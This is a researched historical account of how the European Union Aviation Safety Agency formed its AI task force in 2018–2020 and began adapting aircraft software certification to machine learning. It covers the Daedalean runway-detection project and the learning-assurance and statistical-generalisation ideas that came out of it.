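# How the European Union Aviation Safety Agency began its work on artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2020

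## Aviation's software rules and the machine-learning projects that tested them

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the European Union body that certifies aircraft designs and drafts safety rules for civil aviation. In October 2018 it set up an internal task force on artificial intelligence, and in February 2020 it published the resulting plan, the *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0*. The plan was mainly about machine learning, which means building software by adjusting a model to data instead of writing each rule by hand. Aviation authorities had approved ordinary aircraft software for decades and had a settled method for doing so. By 2018 several companies and research groups were building aviation systems that depended on machine learning, which did not fit that method.

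In its roadmap, EASA (2020) lists its core processes as certification, rulemaking, organisation approvals and standardisation. Certification is the formal finding that an aircraft, or a system on it, meets the safety rules. Organisation approvals cover the companies that design, build and maintain aircraft, and standardisation means checking that national authorities apply the rules consistently. Machine learning affects all four processes, but the difficulty it creates is easiest to see in certification.

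### The safety objective and the usual route for software

For large aeroplanes, the central safety objective is paragraph 1309 of EASA's certification specifications, CS 25.1309, which requires failures to be less likely the more harm they would do. In the wording given by Sassofia (2024), a training company, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. A hazardous one must be "extremely remote", and a major one "remote". A catastrophic condition would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane, according to a companion article (Sassofia, 2024). The matching American guidance, *AC 25.1309-1*, calls for an average probability per flight hour below one in a billion for a catastrophic condition and below one in 100,000 for a major one.

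Engineers can estimate such rates for a pump or a relay because they have watched thousands of others wear out. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in it appears every time the triggering conditions occur. Nobody can fly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to rule such mistakes out. Aviation therefore relies on development assurance, in which the developer shows that a disciplined process left little room for mistakes, rather than measuring how often the software fails.

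The accepted version of that process is a standard called ED-12C in Europe and DO-178C in the United States. EASA's guidance document *AMC 20-115D* (2017) makes it an acceptable means, though not the only one, of showing that airborne software complies with the rules. Aviation Today (2017) reported that the agency issued the document in October 2017, after two years of work with the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and with industry associations. An applicant may propose another method, but it must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for the specific product. This approach did not forbid neural networks, but an applicant who wanted to use one had to find a way to apply the familiar standard to it or propose another method.

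The path takes more work when a fault could do more harm. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes five software levels, from A, where failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Each level has its own list of objectives. At the higher levels, the developer writes high-level requirements (what the software must do), refines them into low-level requirements (detailed enough to program from), writes the code, and keeps records that link these items in both directions. Reviews and tests follow, along with a measurement of how much of the code the tests exercised, called structural coverage.

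### A warning horn and a runway finder

A landing-gear warning suits this method very well. Under the CAA's *CS 26.200 Landing gear aural warning*, the British text of the rule, the device must sound continuously whenever the flaps extend beyond the approach climb setting and the landing gear is not fully extended and locked. (Aeroplanes without an established approach setting have a slightly different flap condition.) A supplier could turn that into a high-level requirement almost word for word. The low-level requirement, call it LLR-07, would name the two signals and the exact flap angle, and the code would be about this long:

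```
// [LLR-07]
if (flap_angle > APPROACH_LIMIT && !gear_down_and_locked)
    sound_horn();
```

The comment on the first line is the trace. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) point out in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that a trace is typically just a tag that an engineer types in by hand. Tracing is useful because it exposes code that no requirement explains. Suppose the programmer had added a third condition that kept the horn silent above a certain airspeed. No requirement mentions airspeed, so the engineer would have no tag to enter and would have discovered either a missing requirement or an unwanted function. Checking in the other direction, from requirements to code, catches requirements that the programmer forgot to implement.

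Three tests are enough for the horn:

| Test | Flaps beyond the limit | Gear down and locked | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | sounds |
| 2 | yes | yes | silent |
| 3 | no | no | silent |

Test 1 alone runs every statement. Tests 1 and 2 together produce both outcomes of the decision. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, applies at Level A and needs all three tests, because the developer must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the flaps. This measure would also reveal the stray airspeed condition, since no test written from the requirements would vary it.

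The horn in this example could be replaced with a neural network that locates the runway in an image from a forward camera. Daedalean, a Zurich start-up, later flight-tested such a system in a joint project with the FAA, according to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*.

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of input numbers, W and b hold numbers called weights, and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Engineers choose the number and shape of the layers, and a training algorithm sets the weights. The engineers collect images, mark the runway in each, and define a loss function, which measures how wrong an answer is. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If the network doesn't perform well enough, the engineers change the design or the settings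 and train it again.

Engineers can still write a high-level requirement for a neural network, such as "Find the runway from three kilometres away in daylight". Aravantinos and Diehl note that nobody can expect a network to pass every test, so in practice the requirement has to become a success rate. The problem is with low-level requirements, which must let a programmer write code without further information. No such requirement exists for finding a runway. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that better engineering would not supply one, because if engineers could break the task into steps precise enough to program, they would program them and would not need a network. That seems right, and it means the problem lies more in the kind of task people use networks for than in the networks themselves.

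Traceability is also a problem. The network's code can be traced, since it consists of loops that multiply and add, but the same loops could detect other objects. The network finds runways because of its weights, perhaps millions of them, and no engineer can link any one of them to a requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore treat the traceability objectives as unachievable for a trained model. EASA attributed the difficulty to the data, because the training set and the training process determine the network's behaviour. This makes it hard to keep a link to the higher requirements or to show that the data are complete. If the training images include no snow-covered runways, the function has a gap that no reviewer will find by reading the code.

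Aravantinos and Diehl proposed a partial solution. The training data, the network's design and the training settings would together serve as the low-level requirements, and engineers would trace each image to one part of a written description of the domain. In their example, from road driving, "urban" is divided into categories such as one-way streets and roundabouts. A reviewer could then check why each image was chosen, but the network's weights would be no easier to interpret.

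A developer can still meet the structural coverage objective without learning anything, because any image, whether of a runway or a cow, passes through essentially the same arithmetic. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved full code coverage.

Another problem, EASA warned, is that a machine-learning application's output can vary with changes in the input too slight for a person to notice. The horn has one threshold, so a tester can try flap angles just to either side of it, but an image has no such threshold. Testing every possible image is also impractical. The horn has four combinations of conditions, while a one-megapixel grey image with 256 shades has 256 to the power of one million possible versions. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers train a network on powerful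 computers and then move it to a less powerful processor on the aircraft, which can introduce subtle differences.

Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, a neural network gives the same answer for the same image, so the common complaint that neural networks are "non-deterministic" is mostly mistaken. Daedalean's chief executive, Luuk van Dijk, called it a basic misconception in Vertical's *How Daedalean plans to certify its AI-based autopilot*. EASA likewise preferred to speak of unpredictability, meaning that engineers may be unable to foresee or explain a network's result for an image unlike those in the training set.

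CS 25.1309 suited machine learning better than the software standard did. EASA judged that the paragraph could still serve for systems with machine learning, provided that additional means of compliance and standards became available. *New approaches for the certification of AI based systems in civil aeronautics* (2019), a set of slides from ANITI, a research institute in Toulouse, shows how large that condition was. The researchers examined a system that works out a vehicle's position on an airport from camera images, using a neural network to interpret the scene. They classed an undetected wrong position as hazardous because it could end in a collision, and so set a limit of one occurrence in ten million flight hours. To show that a design meets the limit, an engineer needs failure probabilities for its components. For the component that estimates motion from the images, the researchers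 had only a list of causes of failure, including poor light, smoke, reflections on water and scenes that give a false sense of motion, as when a departing train makes a passenger on the next track feel that his own is moving. They listed assigning probabilities to these causes as a next step.

The difficulty is much smaller for the least critical software. DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, and Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network with fixed weights can satisfy all the remaining objectives. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a study of a network that reads airport signs, extended the same approach to Level C and ran into the traceability and coverage problems again. The FAA has since agreed on a method of compliance for one small network at Level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace built this network to recommend cruising altitudes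 to a pilot, who makes the decision. A network whose output guides a landing would be unlikely to qualify for Level D.

### Warnings before 2018

Specialists had anticipated much of this. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008), of NASA's Ames Research Center, observed that flight controls with learning algorithms had not reached commercial use after five decades of research on adaptive control, and gave certification as the reason. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA by Rockwell Collins and SIFT, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) identified certification's underlying assumption, that developers completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. In April 2016, the FAA published a report on software assurance for adaptive systems, based on research by NASA Langley and Honeywell.

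An adaptive controller violates both parts of the assumption, because its behaviour is not completely specified and keeps changing in flight. The runway finder has fixed weights, so its behaviour does not change after take-off, but nobody has completely specified that behaviour. In 2019 the ANITI researchers cited the NASA study for the unqualified claim that existing standards were "inapplicable", which the later work on Level D suggests was a little too strong.

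### The cockpit projects

An EASA representative told Avionics International that the agency received its first formal applications for AI-based aircraft systems in 2019, but declined to identify them, citing confidentiality. No public document found so far shows EASA dealing with any of the projects below before October 2018. Companies and regulators seldom publish their informal conversations, so some may well have taken place earlier.

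Daedalean is the best documented case. Van Dijk started the company in 2016 with Anna Chernova, a helicopter pilot and fellow former Google employee, to develop flight without human pilots (Whittle, 2020). The motive was partly commercial. In Uniting Aviation's *Is there an autonomous flying car in your future?*, van Dijk estimated that an air taxi would need to fly 1,500 to 1,700 hours a year to cover its costs, and doubted that enough licensed pilots would want the job. The company's project entry on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, cites the same shortage. Daedalean's convolutional neural networks, a type suited to images, were meant to give an autopilot the view that a human pilot gets by looking out of the window.

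The company was thinking about regulators when the task force began. On 12 October 2018 van Dijk (2018), in *Airworthy AI; challenges of certification*, told an audience that deep neural networks were the only feasible option for full autonomy and that satisfying the safety authorities would require new methods of proof. The talk is evidence of intent, but not of a meeting with EASA. The first joint work on record came later. Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020) describes a March 2020 report as the result of ten months' work, which puts the start at about May 2019.

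Thales, the French avionics maker, was developing a virtual assistant for its FlytX cockpit that would recognise a pilot's speech and what the pilot intended to do with the flight. According to Avionics International, Thales demonstrated the assistant in Toulouse in November, evidently of 2019. The article doesn't link the assistant or the demonstration to an application at EASA.

Airbus ran its trials from 2018 to 2020 under the name ATTOL (autonomous taxi, take-off and landing). In December 2019, an A350 test aircraft took off automatically using image-recognition software that processed the view from on-board cameras. It is not known whether Airbus discussed the project with EASA at the outset, but the ANITI slides of 2019 list staff from both Airbus and Thales as contributors to a group studying how to certify systems that contain machine learning.

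### The air traffic projects

Machine learning had gone further on the ground, at least in research. Between 2016 and 2018, SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, supported several projects that EASA later described in the roadmap. One of them, MALORCA, used machine learning to adapt speech recognition software to any airport at low cost. Controllers still give most instructions to pilots by radio and then have to type the same information into their own system, and speech recognition can spare them the typing. DART and COPTRA worked on trajectory prediction, using models trained on recorded flights to estimate, before or during a flight, how an aircraft would perform. The roadmap shows that EASA knew of all three projects by February 2020, but not when it first learned of them. EASA later used one kind of trajectory prediction, that of climb and descent rates,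 as a worked example in its own guidance.

Less is on record about the NM Lab at EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that manages Europe's air traffic network. The lab grew out of interest in machine learning among the Network Manager's software staff from 2018 onwards. Its earliest visible link with EASA dates from July 2020, when one of the people who started the lab joined the agency on secondment.

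At Heathrow, the British air navigation provider NATS tried out AIMEE, a neural-network platform from Searidge Technologies. According to Avionics International, the images came from 18 ultra-high-definition cameras on the control tower and others along the northern runway. The network was meant to identify when the runway was clear for take-offs and arrivals in low visibility. NATS announced the trial in January 2019, three months after EASA formed its task force. National authorities oversaw most air traffic control equipment in those years, so neither AIMEE nor the SESAR prototypes would have come to EASA for certification the way a cockpit system would.

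A committee agenda is the closest thing to a documented contact before the task force. The Industry Consultation Body (ICB) advises the European Commission on air traffic policy, and EASA held an observer's seat on it. ICB's *Annual Status Report 2018* (2018) records that its technical sub-group spent the second half of the year on the assurance of connected air traffic systems, with machine learning among the "new" concerns. The sub-group met on 5 October 2018, but the report doesn't list who attended. At most, the report makes it likely that somebody at EASA knew the air traffic industry had begun to worry about how to assure such software.

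### Two changes in European Union policy

The law that governs EASA also changed in September 2018, when the new Basic Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, entered into force. As EASA quotes it, one of the Regulation's aims in Article 1 is to "promote research and innovation, inter alia, in regulatory, certification and oversight processes". That made supporting innovation part of the agency's task, although EASA said more modestly that the Regulation allowed it to support innovation better. Recital 12 probably mattered more for machine learning, because it calls for measures that focus on objectives and allow different means of achieving them. CS 25.1309 already set an objective of that kind, but neural networks lacked an accepted means of meeting it.

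The second change came from the European Commission, which published a strategy on artificial intelligence in April 2018. EASA summarised the funding as €20 billion a year from public and private sources over the following decade, with €1 billion a year from the Commission. The Commission also wanted to make shared data available in several fields, including transport. A High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence followed in June 2018 to support the strategy and advise the Commission on ethical, legal and social questions. The group's guidelines of April 2019 named seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. The guidelines were not binding, but EASA adopted the approach for aviation and undertook to help test it. The order of events in 2018 (strategy, expert group, Basic Regulation, task force) suggests that EU policy helped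 to prompt the agency's decision, though no published document from that year shows the Commission asking EASA to act.

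## The task force of October 2018 and its staff

The fullest public account of why EASA acted is the agency's own, and it dates from February 2020, sixteen months after the task force began. In the roadmap's introduction, EASA listed three things that the group had to identify for every affected part of the agency's work:

- the main opportunities and challenges that AI would bring to aviation;
- the possible effects on the agency's own organisation, processes and regulations;
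- the courses of action that the agency should take in response.

Some of the opportunities were for EASA itself, as a possible user of AI as well as its regulator. Since 2017 the agency had been running a trial of Data4Safety, a programme that pools flight data, safety reports and weather data from airlines, manufacturers and national authorities. EASA thought machine learning could find anomalies in these data, or correlations between sources that analysts had missed. It also expected that algorithms could estimate the fuel consumption of almost any flight, which would help it assess aviation's effect on the climate.

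The group's job was to produce a plan, and its mandate gave it no power to approve a system or change a rule. The mandate's wording comes from the finished roadmap, so it may be tidier than the instructions the group received in 2018.

### The fear of a knowledge gap

EASA worried most about a gap in knowledge between its own experts, who had no direct part in developing AI systems, and the engineers in industry who were building them. It warned that this gap could be "detrimental to the fulfilment of the EASA core safety functions".

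The danger is clear in certification, where EASA's specialists judge evidence that the applicant has prepared. Suppose the maker of a runway finder reports that its neural network found the runway in 99 per cent of the test images. A specialist should ask whether those images came from the same flights as the training images. Successive frames from one approach look almost alike, so a network could score well on them and still fail at an unfamiliar airport. Someone who knew only the traditional software standard would have had little reason to ask. By 2020 EASA had listed the independence of training and test data as a subject for future guidance.

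EASA's *Annual Activity Report 2018* (2019) makes the worry plausible. The agency provided 2,833 days of technical training that year, but its priorities for new courses were safety management, new risks such as cybersecurity, and the new Basic Regulation. It relied on outside companies for data scientists to work on Data4Safety. In November 2018, a month after the task force began, it signed a four-year framework contract for data analytics, worth €5 million, with Indra Business Consulting, probably for the same programme. Such a contract could help EASA find safety trends, but certification experts would not learn from it how to question an applicant.

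Recruitment did little to help, because 34 people left the agency in 2018 and it signed only 23 new employment contracts. These figures do not show how many of EASA's roughly 770 staff understood machine learning. The agency itself judged that it had a knowledge gap, but it published no measurement of the gap in the roadmap.

EASA thought closing the gap would take more than courses. It wanted its staff to work with machine learning as soon as possible, discuss it with peers in industry and at other authorities, and gain practical experience through partnerships with companies.

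The agency also expected more industry projects to include machine learning and wanted to be able to support them. Besides the difference in knowledge, EASA foresaw difficulty in adapting the rules early enough for companies to use the technology, adapting its own processes, and bringing in newcomers who did not necessarily share aviation's safety culture. A start-up from outside the industry might know far more than EASA about neural networks but far less about failure conditions, so they would need to learn from each other.

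In the roadmap's foreword, EASA's Executive Director, Patrick Ky, gave a broader reason. He compared the arrival of AI with that of jet engines in the 1950s and fly-by-wire controls in the 1980s, and thought AI's impact would probably be unprecedented. He wanted the agency to answer four questions: how to prepare for certifying AI systems, which standards and methods to develop, how to establish public trust in such systems, and how to bring ethical concerns, such as transparency and fairness, into safety certification.

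EASA gave these reasons in 2020, after it had received its first applications involving AI, so they may include things the task force learned during its work. The knowledge gap seems the most likely to have been a reason from the start, because an agency that already had the expertise would have had less need for a special group to work out what AI meant for it.

### The innovation network and the Innovation Cell

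The task force grew out of a wider effort to acquaint the agency with new technologies. EASA (2020) described AI as the "first key topic" of its innovation network, a group of staff from several directorates who shared knowledge of new technologies, in a diagram in its slides for a November 2020 symposium on vertical take-off aircraft. The diagram also shows the task force, the first roadmap and the Innovation Cell, which coordinated this work and the agency's partnerships with industry.

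The diagram shows how EASA presented the arrangement two years later, and the Innovation Cell may not have existed in October 2018. EASA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2019* (2020) refers to the Cell as something the agency's research should help to develop. In the same report, the agency stated that it had set up the network in 2018.

The task force drew on several directorates because AI could affect the work of more than one. As EASA described its structure in 2018, the Certification Directorate dealt with aircraft designs, while Flight Standards covered operations, maintenance, crew licences, air traffic management and aerodromes. Strategy & Safety Management planned new rules and analysed safety data. A neural network in the cockpit would concern Certification first, but if it changed the pilot's job, Flight Standards would have to consider crew training. A system outside the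 cockpit that predicted when an engine part would fail could change how an airline maintained its fleet. If each directorate had worked alone, an applicant might have met different expectations for similar software. EASA chose in the roadmap to develop one common policy on machine learning for all these areas.

The network held ten sessions in 2019, a mix of lectures and workshops, some with speakers from industry. The topics included AI, digitalisation, blockchain and electric aviation. EASA did not report how many sessions dealt with AI or how many people attended, so it is unclear how far the sessions succeeded in spreading knowledge.

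EASA's work programme for 2019 also called for at least two task forces "to build innovation knowledge and capacity". Only the one on AI came about. At the end of the year, EASA reported that it still had to choose a subject for the second, and it gave no reason for the delay. The agency had already launched a separate project in 2018 on electric and hybrid aircraft, which might otherwise have seemed an obvious subject. In 2019, its experts also had unplanned work on the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal accidents. EASA spent nine months examining the aircraft's full flight control system, an effort it compared to certifying a new derivative aircraft. This work may have delayed the second task force, but that is a guess.

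### October 2018 or 2019?

EASA dated the launch of the AI task force to October 2018 in its roadmap of February 2020. In its annual report for 2019, which its Management Board adopted in June 2020, EASA placed the launch in 2019.

The annual report for 2018 does not settle the question, because it never mentions AI, machine learning or the task force. Its executive summary covers drones, cybersecurity, digitalisation and electric aircraft. The closest passages concern the first Innovation Partnership Contracts, under which EASA's experts work with companies on early concepts, and an effort by Flight Standards to respond faster to emerging technologies. When EASA listed the new technologies and concepts in its updated safety plan, it included unmanned, electric and hybrid aircraft but not AI.

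This omission is only weak evidence that the task force did not yet exist. EASA's annual reports follow the work programme for the year, and the Management Board had adopted the 2018 programme in November 2017, so a group formed eleven months later had no obvious heading to go under. The 2018 report also omits the innovation network, though EASA later dated it to that year. The report does mention a task force on gender balance and another, shared with the International Civil Aviation Organization, on language proficiency. The AI group may have seemed too small or too new to mention.

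EASA may have given the later date, 2019, for the task force because the target was set for that year. The Management Board adopted the 2019 work programme in February 2019, when the AI group, if the roadmap is right, had already existed for four months. Whoever filled in the results could then have counted an existing group towards the new target. The entry just above weakens this explanation a little, because it correctly dates the innovation network, also a target for 2019, to 2018.

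Both dates could also be right if a few people began work in October 2018 and the agency formally launched the group some months later.

The third possibility is a simple mistake. The 2019 report has other inconsistencies. In one chapter EASA counted one new Innovation Partnership Contract and six memoranda of cooperation for the year, and in another it counted two contracts and five memoranda. The decision adopting the report also carries two dates, 25 June at the top and 26 June above the signature.

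October 2018 is the better-supported date. It is more precise, and it comes from the document the task force existed to produce. The other date comes from one line in a report on the whole agency. But EASA published both dates in 2020, so minutes or a memo from late 2018 would be stronger evidence than either.

### Who did the work

EASA did not name the task force's members in the roadmap, in its annual report for 2018 or in the 2019 report's entry on the group. The best available evidence is EASA's set of slides from November 2020, which shows an AI project team of 25 people, identified only by first name, alongside all five of the agency's directorates. By then the roadmap was nine months old and the team was putting it into practice. Some of the 25 had probably served on the task force, but the slides do not show which, or how large the original group was.

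Patrick Ky was the agency's Executive Director throughout. The Management Board had renewed Ky's term for five years from 1 September 2018, a month before the task force began. Ky wrote the roadmap's foreword and headed the Executive Directorate, whose objectives, as listed by EASA, included the innovation targets for both the network and the task forces. The group therefore probably had Ky's backing from the start, although none of these documents shows who proposed it.

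The slides give the full names and job titles of three other people, and the order of the slides suggests what each person presented. The titles date from 2020, so they do not prove that any of the three belonged to the task force in 2018.

Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI project manager, was a senior expert in software, a field whose approval methods machine learning had disrupted. Soudain opened the presentation, explained the agency's ideas for making machine learning trustworthy, and was the contact for questions. Those ideas included learning assurance, the agency's proposed counterpart to development assurance.

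Alain Leroy, Principal Advisor to the Certification Director, covered the innovation network and the roadmap's timetable, which concerned the whole agency. Because Leroy worked in certification and most of the technical slides were about it, the certification directorate probably had a leading part in the work, at least by 2020.

Xavier Henriquel was an expert in safety assessment, the analysis of possible failures that CS 25.1309 requires. Henriquel presented the agency's joint study with Daedalean, including its finding that traditional safety assessment methods could, with some adaptations, accommodate neural networks.

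The team slide includes the first names Jean-Marc and Hassan, possibly Jean-Marc Cluzeau and Hassan Semde. EASA gave no surname or job title for either, so the slide is not enough to confirm who they were or what they contributed.

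## What EASA learned from industry in 2019

In 2019 EASA had two kinds of agreement with companies for learning about new technology. Under an Innovation Partnership Contract, a company pays for EASA's experts to work on one defined project. EASA and a company can also sign a Memorandum of Cooperation, in which they agree to share knowledge across a wider field.

### Contracts and memoranda

The agency's current request form shows how a contract begins, though some details may have differed in 2019. A company describes the questions it wants assessed, lists the tasks for EASA's experts with the hours for each, and proposes a timeline and a final product, usually a report. EASA may refuse the request, or delay it if the idea is immature or the experts are busy. Once both sides have signed, EASA bills the company for working hours and travel.

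EASA's web page on the scheme, *Innovation Services*, gives a liquid-hydrogen airliner as a typical subject. Such an aircraft may not be feasible, and the existing rules do not cover it. Much the same was true of machine learning in the cockpit. By the end of a contract, EASA expects to have judged whether the concept is feasible and to have drafted first policies, guidelines and a plan for changing the rules. The company finds out early what EASA is likely to require, and pays for the agency to learn about the technology from the people building it.

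The company does not get an approval, because the work takes place outside certification. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report on a second contract with Daedalean, warns that nothing in it is binding advice or should create expectations of a future approval. One awkward aspect of the arrangement is that a company pays the regulator and helps it develop ideas for rules that the company will later have to meet. Publishing the results, as EASA did with Daedalean, at least lets competitors and critics examine those ideas.

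Memoranda are looser than contracts. Airbus (2019) announced one in which its helicopter division and EASA agreed to pool their experience of vertical take-off aircraft and help develop rules for them. It focused on electric aircraft and high-speed flight, each a subject broad enough for several contracts.

The certification chapter of EASA's annual report for 2019 lists one new contract, two already running and five in final negotiation. It also lists six new memoranda with companies and national institutions. (The chapter on the Executive Directorate gives slightly different totals.) The agency used only 58 per cent of the hours it had planned for contracts because it signed fewer than expected. EASA said the shortfall caused no difficulty, since the hours were not a measure of certification performance. However, the agency's experts got less of this kind of practice than their managers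 had intended.

### The first project with Daedalean

The new contract was probably Daedalean's, although EASA's annual report does not name the company. Sources disagree about when the project began. Cima and colleagues describe ten months of work from July 2019 to March 2020, but those dates span nine months at most. The aviation news service AIN (2020) reported that the ten-month study ended in January 2020, which would put the start at about April 2019. While the project was under way, Vertical also reported that the final report was expected in January, with a public version to follow. A spring start fits the ten months best, and July may be a mistake or the date of a later formality.

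The full report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), has 135 pages, and EASA and Daedalean published a 104-page extract in March 2020. The survey *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) cites it under nine names, in two alphabetical groups: Cluzeau, Henriquel, Rebender and Soudain, then van Dijk, Gronskiy, Haber, Perret-Gentil and Polak. The grouping suggests that the first four were from EASA and the other five from Daedalean. Rebender may be the "Gernot" on the agency's team slide of November 2020. The second report lists Jean-Marc Cluzeau and Hassan Semde as EASA authors, so they are probably the Jean-Marc and Hassan on the same slide.

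Guillaume Soudain led the project for the agency, and David Haber, Daedalean's head of machine learning, led it for the company. In the joint announcement, which Airscope reprinted, van Dijk thanked the experts of the AI Task Force and "the group led by Guillaume Soudain". This is good evidence that Soudain belonged to the task force by early 2020, though not that he was a founding member.

Daedalean supplied the use case, a landing guidance system that finds the runway with a camera and a neural network. Most of the report applies to any supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples labeled with the right answers.

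### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw software development as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements to code, and the right arm runs up through the tests that check each level of requirements. The project's main proposal was to turn the V into a W, because a neural network is built twice, first as a trained model on a powerful computer and then as the version that runs on the aircraft, and each version needs checking.

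The W starts with requirements, as the V does. For a runway finder, these might include a success rate and the distances and weather conditions the system must handle. In the next step, data management, engineers collect and label images that match the requirements and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.

Before training, the engineers decide how to measure errors, which network designs to try, how to choose between them, and which computers and software to use. This stage is called learning process management. During training, an algorithm adjusts each candidate network on the training set, and the engineers compare the candidates on the validation set. They repeat these steps until they have chosen one network.

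At the middle peak of the W, engineers run that network on the test set, which they have not used before, to estimate how well it will perform on new images and find out when it fails. They pass the failures to the specialists who carry out the safety assessment.

The second half begins with implementation, in which engineers move the network to the aircraft's own processor. This can change the network's answers, for example if the processor stores each weight with fewer digits. The engineers therefore test the network again on the aircraft's hardware, measuring its speed and memory use, as they would for any software, and confirming that it is still accurate enough. Next, an independent check of the data establishes that the images covered the requirements and that the engineers used each data set properly. Finally, the engineers verify the system against its original requirements.

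This process gives a reviewer a defined point at which to object that the data include no snow-covered runways, though it does not make the weights traceable.

### The generalisation guarantee

The test at the middle of the W is useful only if it reveals something about images that nobody has tested. Generalisation is the ability to do as well on new data as on the data used in development, and EASA described a guarantee of it as crucial to learning assurance. The project drew on statistical learning theory, in which the guarantee usually has this form:

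```
With probability at least 1 − δ:   E_out ≤ E_in + ε
```

E_in is the network's average error on the images the engineers have, and E_out is its average error on the images it will process in service. The margin ε is the most by which E_out may exceed E_in, and δ is the risk that this limit fails because the engineers' images happened to be unusually easy.

Engineers can try to calculate ε in advance from the number of training images and the flexibility of the network. Flexibility matters because a very flexible network can memorise its training images and learn little about runways in general. In the classical theory, ε is very roughly the square root of d/n, where n is the number of images and d is a measure of flexibility, typically at least about as large as the number of weights. A network with a million weights and 100,000 training images would have an ε of about 3, which is useless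 because an error rate cannot exceed 1. In its later guidance, EASA asks for bounds of this kind but accepts that they are usually too loose for large networks, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out.

A separate test set gives a much tighter margin. For one fixed network and n independent test images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

```
ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )
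```

With 10,000 images and a δ of 5 per cent, ε is about 0.012. If the network failed on 1 per cent of the test images, the engineers could be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate was below 2.2 per cent.

Aviation's targets are far lower than that, and even a perfect test score does not come close to showing that a network meets the strictest ones. The following illustration is not from the Daedalean report. If a network's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, an engineer needs about 3/p tests with no failures, because a network with failure rate p would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing that many.

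| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time to label them at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 8 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 3½ days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 95 years |

The tests must be independent, but successive frames from one approach are not, so an engineer may need closer to 30,000 approaches than 30,000 frames.

Reusing the test set also invalidates the calculation. A network that fails once in 10,000 images has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 30,000 tests. If engineers test 20 such networks whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Cima and colleagues corrected the first report on this point, calling its wording "somewhat misleading". They explained that engineers must choose between candidate networks during training, without using the test set. Engineers may test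 several networks on it only under careful control.

Engineers can avoid the statistics altogether if they can test every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a system with a limited grid of possible inputs, where engineers compare the network with a table of correct answers at every point on the grid and store all the differences. This method would not help a runway finder, because there are far too many possible camera images to test.

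### From the network to the landing system

The project dealt with the limit by assessing the landing system as a whole, so the network did not have to meet the safety target alone. Cima and colleagues say the first report combined the generalisation guarantee with runtime monitoring and filtering. A runtime monitor checks in flight whether incoming images resemble those used in development. A filter compares successive estimates of the runway's position and can reject one that suddenly jumps. If the rest of the system catches enough of the network's mistakes, the network needs only a failure rate that engineers can demonstrate by testing.

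How many mistakes it catches is hard to establish. Suppose the network is wrong on one frame in 1,000 and the system fails only after three wrong frames in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of three together would be one in a billion. But fog that hides the runway in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so an engineer cannot simply multiply the three probabilities. The second project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021, returned to both filtering and monitoring because its participants thought the first had not covered them enough.

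According to the joint announcement, the first project's calculations showed it was feasible to guarantee the safety of neural networks at the appropriate levels of criticality. EASA was more cautious in its own statement. It said the work had relied on certain assumptions and one use case, and that the agency still had to generalise and complete the guidelines. Haber also said more work was needed before full certification.

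The most important assumption is that the images in service come from the same range of conditions, in the same proportions, as those used in development. If a camera lens gets dirty and the development images were all clean, the guarantee no longer applies. The monitor is meant to detect such cases, but somebody then has to show that the monitor works. The first project also studied generalisation largely without considering the computers the network would run on, and it left most questions about moving a network to aircraft hardware to the second project. Given these conditions, "feasible" is best read as a theoretical result for one well-described system.

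A year later, DEEL, another working group on certification, published a white paper on similar topics. Cima and colleagues describe its findings as compatible with theirs. EASA used the project's landing system as a worked example, about 14 pages long, in the second edition of its guidance on machine learning. It also worked with larger companies on the subject, under a contract with Boeing on automatic taxiing and another with Collins Aerospace on using mathematical proof in learning assurance.

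### The first applications

According to Avionics International, EASA received its first applications to certify AI-based aircraft systems in 2019, including technology to assist pilots. These applications asked EASA to approve a product, unlike a partnership contract, which produces a report. The applications were confidential, and it is not known whether Daedalean was among the applicants.

EASA told Avionics International that it had taken the 2025 date in its roadmap from the applicants, who hoped to have their systems certified by then. Counting back from 2025, the agency concluded that it needed to publish its first guidance in 2021, while the applicants were still developing their systems.

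The applications came after October 2018, so if EASA formed the task force that month, they cannot be the reason, although earlier conversations with the same companies might have been. The joint announcement of March 2020 gives some support to the later date, 2019. But according to the announcement, EASA also set up the task force "in line with" a roadmap that it published only in 2020, so the announcement's chronology is weak evidence.

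### A group to write the standard

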